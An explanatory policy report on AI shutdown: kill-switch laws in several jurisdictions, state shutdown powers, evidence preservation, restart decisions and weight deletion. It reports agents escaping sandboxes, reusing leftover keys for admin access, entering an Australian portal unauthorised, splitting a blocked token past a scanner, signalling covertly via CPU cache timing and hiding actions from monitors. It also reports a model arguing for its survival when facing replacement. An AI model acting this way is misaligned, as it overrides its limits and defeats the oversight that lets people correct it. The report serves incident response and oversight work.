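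The export rules also lack most of the safeguards in the Kill Switch Act. They don't require the government to choose a proportionate measure, tell users what is happening or report to Congress on each order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A company that expects to face some kind of shutdown power anyway might be better off under a dedicated law.

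### The European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with shutdown separately for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to give the people overseeing it a "stop" button or a similar way to halt it in a safe state. The person pressing the button will usually work for the business using the system. Under Article 20, the maker must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. National authorities can also order a withdrawal or recall.

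The EU postponed these company duties in 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. As of December 2026, selling a high-risk system without a stop function does not yet breach the Act.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of fines at the highest rate in the US draft.

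The Article 93 procedure suits a problem that develops over weeks. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no deadline in hours. Withdrawing a model from the EU market leaves it running elsewhere, so an agent on a server in Texas could continue to attack a company in Lyon.

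### The UK and China

In the UK, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days even if approved, though ministers can make new ones. These limits would be worth copying in the American proposals. But the Act wasn't written for AI, and it gives companies no reason to build a working shutdown switch in advance.

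China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan covers all kinds of disaster and does not provide a procedure for stopping a model. Chinese cybersecurity law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval. Such a restriction could cut people off from an AI service, but it would also interrupt everything else that uses the network, and the model's servers might be outside that area.

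### What an established rule looks like

Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required financial firms in the EU that trade by algorithm to install kill switches. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one set and leave the rest.

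The regulation requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. Firms must also have a policy on when to use the function and test their continuity arrangements every year.

Cancelling orders would have solved only part of Knight Capital's problem, because its software would have kept sending new ones. The regulation requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself, and other ways to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. They must be able to shut it down without disrupting the market.

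An equivalent rule for AI agents would require a company to know which agent took each action, to cancel everything still waiting in a queue, and to have someone ready to finish or reverse the rest. The trading rule is easier to enforce because an order has a standard form and the exchange keeps its own record of it, whereas an agent's actions may be emails, code changes and payments in a dozen systems. For payments, at least, a regulator could start with nearly the same rule.

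### Should the state have this power?

The main argument for letting the state order a shutdown is that a company may keep a dangerous system running because others bear most of the harm. A legal duty to have a switch doesn't change that incentive. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision with the company, which would lose the most revenue from a shutdown.

Governments may also be needed when one attack works on several companies' models and no company wants to stop alone. The companies could agree to stop together, but they may not trust one another and may worry that such an agreement would break competition law. A government could order them all to stop at the same time. The House draft does not clearly allow this, because it authorises an order only to "the covered entity at issue". Officials might have to wait for a separate incident at each of the other companies before ordering it to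 stop.

The most practical objection to a state order is that officials know less than the company. They learn of an incident late, often from the company's own report, which the House draft would give the company 15 days to file. Consulting two other departments takes more time. Even OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to stop the September training run. A state order is therefore unlikely to stop a fast-moving agent. It is more useful when the danger lasts for days and the company won't act, which is roughly the role California's report gives it.

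Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes two further objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. He also expects a legal standard to create a false baseline of safety, which companies would meet and then stop trying to exceed. The second objection is weaker for shutdown than for most safety rules, because companies don't visibly compete on how quickly they can switch their products off. A minimum standard would probably make shutdowns faster on average.

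The risk of political misuse is harder to dismiss. Before the June order, the Department of War had already broken with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the order, but customers and investors could reasonably wonder whether it did. A president could also threaten to shut down a company whose chatbot embarrasses him, and the threat might work without any order. The House draft's narrow triggers and report to Congress would help, but an expiry date would help more. If every order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, officials could still act within an hour but would have to show the judge their evidence to keep the order in force.

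Foreign users get almost no protection from any of this. A US order can cut off a hospital in Leeds from a model, and the hospital can't petition Homeland Security because only the company may do so. The House draft tells the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but US law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States. Other governments might respond by favouring domestic or open models, including some that nobody could recall in an emergency. The US government could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to warn its allies and to exempt their hospitals and emergency services where the fault allows.

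### The switch as a target

Anyone who gains control of a shutdown switch can cause a nationwide outage. The danger grows if a law requires every large developer to have one, because attackers will know that it exists and roughly what it must be able to do.

US law requires telecommunications companies to build in a way for the authorities to carry out wiretaps, and in 2024 American newspapers reported that hackers linked to China had got into systems used for that purpose. A switch that the government could operate remotely would carry a similar risk for every AI company connected to it. The House bill avoids this risk because, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out each order itself.

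An attacker could still forge an order. Criminals have used hacked police email accounts to send technology companies fake emergency requests for customer data, and some companies complied because they thought a life was at risk. A forged shutdown order would create the same pressure to act before checking. The duty officer should call the agency back on a number the company already has, and two people should confirm any order that affects every customer. These checks add a few minutes to decision time, which matters little for an order that has already passed through three government departments.

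Attackers might also provoke a genuine shutdown order by tricking a model into behaving as though it were resisting shutdown, then reporting it. Officials would be harder to fool if they could order a brief restriction while they examined the evidence, rather than only being able to turn the model off.

### Continuity for dependent services

None of these AI laws and proposals clearly requires a developer to keep dependent services running after a stop. The House draft comes closest. Under it, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring, among other measures, that an operation move to a backup system or an earlier model, but the department could decide against it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, but not to provide a replacement.

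The "safe state" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects the people near a machine when it halts, but does not require anyone to finish the machine's work. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one optional way to make a high-risk system robust. The algorithmic-trading regulation is much stricter, but the firm running the algorithm is usually left with the unfinished trades, so it has its own reasons to plan for them.

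The clearest duties to keep services running during a shutdown fall on customers. DORA, for example, requires EU banks to have exit strategies, but a hospital may have no such duty. A shutdown law could fill part of this gap by requiring developers to warn safety-critical customers first and tell them which older models don't have the fault.

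## What happens after the stop?

The operator has to check that a shutdown worked, whoever ordered it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported that by 23 July 2026 it had shut down every job using the family of research models most involved. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version, which it had missed because that version handled little traffic. Staff who look only for busy machines can overlook such a copy, so they should check every entry in the inventory. They should also check records that the AI system doesn't produce itself, such as the cloud host's bill or the payment provider's log.

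### The first hours

A stopped agent may leave behind credentials or code that another agent can use. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code for forging logins, which earlier agents had left in a shared store. They used these to regain administrator access to the server that supplied software to OpenAI's research jobs. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders that agents had used to exchange messages.

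Staff should then reverse what they can, starting with whatever is still spreading. An OpenAI model once posted a machine-learning technique to a public GitHub project against its instructions. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but others had already copied the technique, and six later record-setting entries credit it.

Outsiders may need to act too, so the operator has to tell them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it linked the break-in to its own agents, and told the public a day later. It was much slower to tell the Australian government about another incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without permission. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity,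 and informed the government 30 days later. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Users need less detail. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests telling the public whether access is paused, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Details that would help someone repeat the attack should go only to people who need them to limit the damage.

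### Keeping the evidence

A hasty stop can destroy the evidence needed to find the cause. Cutting the power erases a machine's memory, including the programs that were running and any passwords they held. Data-centre software often deletes a job's temporary files as soon as the job ends. Reinstalling a machine or restoring a backup can overwrite whatever the agent changed.

The evidence is also hard to recreate, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. OpenAI later replayed some of its long-running model's failures, but warned that the model might not repeat them, partly because staff could not rebuild the original conditions exactly. Staff therefore need to save the exact weights and settings, along with every prompt, answer, tool result and monitoring alert. Xiyue proposes doing this in the first six hours and recording what happened separately from any explanation, before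 a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

Preserving evidence seldom has to delay the stop. In the retailer's example, a faulty agent pays out $6,000 a minute, so spending two minutes copying its memory before stopping it would cost $12,000. If the engineer revokes the payment key first, the refunds stop but the agent keeps running, so the engineer can still copy its memory. Cutting a machine's network connection instead of switching it off also preserves its memory. Control Room leaves a stopped job's own code running, which is a weakness during an attack but useful to investigators afterwards. But if an agent is deleting files on its own machine, staff should switch the machine off and accept the loss of evidence.

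OpenAI benefited from keeping evidence in July. Its agents had stored files in a third party's account. Staff preserved the files before removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face passwords in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after its own break-in, which helped to show that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files, making that connection might have taken longer.

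In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act will require the maker of a high-risk system to inform the authorities of a serious incident before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

### When is it safe to restart?

OpenAI's first repair in July shows how a restart can fail. On 5 July, staff took the compromised software server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the known weaknesses blocked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, and the security evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again, and they then exploited another, previously unknown flaw in the same server.

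The repair closed the route the agents had used, but they were still looking for a way out. Before a restart, testers should therefore check that the old route is closed and try to find new ones. The operator should also rehearse the stop again before restarting, in case the repair has broken it.

Each test keeps the system off for longer, so the operator has to decide how many to run. Suppose each day off costs $1 million, there is a 10% chance that the fault remains, and a restart with the fault would cost $50 million. A one-day test that would detect the fault half the time is worthwhile:

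10% × 50% × $50 million = $2.5 million

If the system passes, the chance that the fault remains falls to about 5.3%. A second, different test of the same quality would then be worth about $1.3 million, so the operator should run it too. If the system passes again, a third test would be worth only about $0.7 million, less than the cost of another day off. The original cost of the shutdown doesn't affect these decisions, because the operator has already paid it.

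The person who approves the restart should not be the one whose project is losing time. Xiyue argues that a developer should not certify its own account as final because, although it has the fastest access to the evidence, it also has strong commercial reasons to reach a convenient conclusion. In all three cases below, the developer judged its own restart.

| OpenAI's stops in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What it required to resume |
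|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before July | In-house access to one model | Not published | New tests, further training and a monitor that follows whole sessions |
| Research systems, from July | Frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use internet tools | Different for each job; two weeks for some training | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Frontier training, from 20 September | Training and in-house use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Attacks on its own defences, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

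### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused a model after it repeatedly worked around restrictions during limited in-house use. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Staff turned such failures into new tests. They also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained it to retain them.

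OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. That judgement is open to question, because one of them was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

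A small set of replays can also miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves seriously in 1% of sessions, it will probably get through 20 of them without doing so:

0.99²⁰ = about 82%

Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 clean sessions. As well as running the replays, OpenAI sensibly limited the restored access to a small group and continued monitoring. In July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not say who had approved restoring access.

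### OpenAI's research systems

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cleared its research jobs one at a time. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first so that this research would lose less time. Work on Astra had to meet the strictest requirements, and OpenAI said on 18 August that a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused. Its largest planned training run also had to wait while staff studied smaller ones for signs of misbehaviour. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

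Clearing each job separately allowed some work to resume early, but it required many decisions. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI still planned to clarify who could approve a restoration. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, had reviewed the repair work, and a board committee had overseen it.

The September pause was broader but much shorter. OpenAI used it to attack its own defences with teams of AI agents. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in nearly all of the services that still connected the research systems to the outside for tasks such as logging and authentication. OpenAI fixed flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company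 found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Training resumed on 1 October with a saved copy of part of the web instead of live internet access. OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped in September. It planned to start a new run instead, which avoids carrying over what that model learned, though a new model trained in a similar way might learn the same habits.

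The restart relies heavily on monitoring, which had its own faults. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the September route, and that its monitoring had not rated all of them as severe as expected. An agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was sometimes taken as a sign that it had not reached an outside service at all. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that, in tests, agents on separate virtual machines also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI added checks for this to its monitors.

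An earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, does not settle whether the October restart was safe. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each group sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, and the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

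OpenAI has since added attacks on its own defences to the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Live internet access remains off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company has not said what those safeguards must achieve. Without specific criteria, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI restored access because it was safe or because of commercial pressure.

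### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's position changed quickly in August. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's claim that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured security tests.

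This stop was narrower than OpenAI's in September because it left lower-risk training running. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October. The company will decide for itself when to end the training delay it announced in November.

### Restarting without a second outage

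Bringing everything back at once can cause another outage, even if the fault is gone. Google Cloud's report on its outage of 12 June 2025 describes a fast stop followed by a slow recovery. In every region where Google runs its services, a faulty policy record crashed the software that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and prepared a "red button" to turn off the faulty part. They applied it everywhere within about 40 minutes of the start of the outage, and most regions then recovered.

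In the largest regions, however, so many copies of the software restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google had not programmed them to wait for random lengths of time before trying again. Staff had to slow the restarts and send some of the load to other databases, so one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also disabled the system Google uses for status updates, so customers received no notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

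Work that builds up during a pause can cause similar trouble. On 4 March 2026, some of OpenAI's models became slow or unavailable for about 30 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explains that a protective control had paused the software that assigns servers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on old information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many servers out of service. Before restarting, staff should therefore discard outdated instructions from the queue and release the rest gradually.

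A large AI model is also slow to load. Suppose 500 servers each need a 1,000-gigabyte copy of the weights from a store that can supply 500 gigabytes a second. If all of them load at the same rate, none is ready for about 17 minutes:

500 × 1,000 ÷ 500 = 1,000 seconds

If the servers load in groups of 50, the first group is ready after 100 seconds and the last still finishes at 1,000 seconds. The operator can use the first servers for its most critical customers and find out whether the fault has returned while most customers are still on the fallback.

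Operators should not announce a full recovery too early. In the outage of December 2024, OpenAI recorded "substantial recovery" of its API at 5:36 p.m., but some models took another two hours to recover. A hospital that stops using its fallback at the first report of recovery may have to switch back to it.

### Taking a system out of service permanently

An operator that decides not to restart the system still has to dismantle it. An unused model or agent can do damage years later if other software can still call it, as happened with Knight Capital's Power Peg.

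The operator should first save the records it will need, because revoking credentials may lock its own staff out of them. It can then revoke the agent's credentials and remove the model from its servers and backups and from its partners' systems. It should also look for derivatives of the model, which may share its faults. In July, OpenAI stopped training and running both its research model and the model's derivatives.

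Some dependencies are easy to overlook because they operate only in an emergency. A customer's software may be set to switch to the old model when the new one fails, and nobody will notice that the old one is gone until then. Old web addresses are also a risk, because if the operator lets one expire, somebody else may be able to register it and receive requests that forgotten software still sends.

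The records should cover what the system did, which version ran when, how it failed and why the operator withdrew it. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires the maker to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Conversation logs are harder to keep responsibly, since they often contain personal information. The operator should limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them, though a court may postpone that date. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

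### Should the weights be deleted?

The security case for deletion is that nobody can steal a model that no longer exists. A thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's filters and monitoring. The risk also adds up over time. If thieves had a 0.5% chance of stealing the weights each year, the chance over 30 years would be:

1 − 0.995³⁰ = about 14%

An old model usually becomes less dangerous as newer ones overtake it, so a theft after thirty years of storage may matter little. Deleting a model also gives no protection if somebody has already copied it. But for a model that is unusually good at hacking or designing weapons, even a few years of storage could be a serious risk.

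In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that get significant use inside the company.

One reason to keep a model's weights after a shutdown is research. Scientists may later want to compare the model with its successors or test it with methods that don't exist yet. Investigators may also need it if an old fault turns up in a newer model. Records of what the model did can't fully replace the weights, because researchers need the weights to ask the model new questions.

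Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and sometimes misbehaved if it had no acceptable way to object. A model might have less reason to resist retirement if it would not be deleted. That is plausible, but Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment showing that the promise changes how a model behaves.

Anthropic acknowledges that the welfare reason is the most speculative. Nobody knows whether AI models have experiences or preferences that matter morally. If they do, deletion could be an irreversible harm, while a preserved model could be run again. It is unclear how much a model would gain from being stored and never run. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they have about future models, though it did not promise to follow those preferences.

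Keeping a model's weights is cheap. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The main expense is guarding them. After July, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its research model to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A developer could go further by keeping a single encrypted copy offline and splitting the key among several people, so that no one could open it alone.

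This kind of storage is probably better than deletion for a model that customers have used, because the research value is high and much of the danger fades. The case for deletion is stronger for a dangerous prototype that few people ever used. Even then, the developer should wait to delete it until investigators have finished with it.
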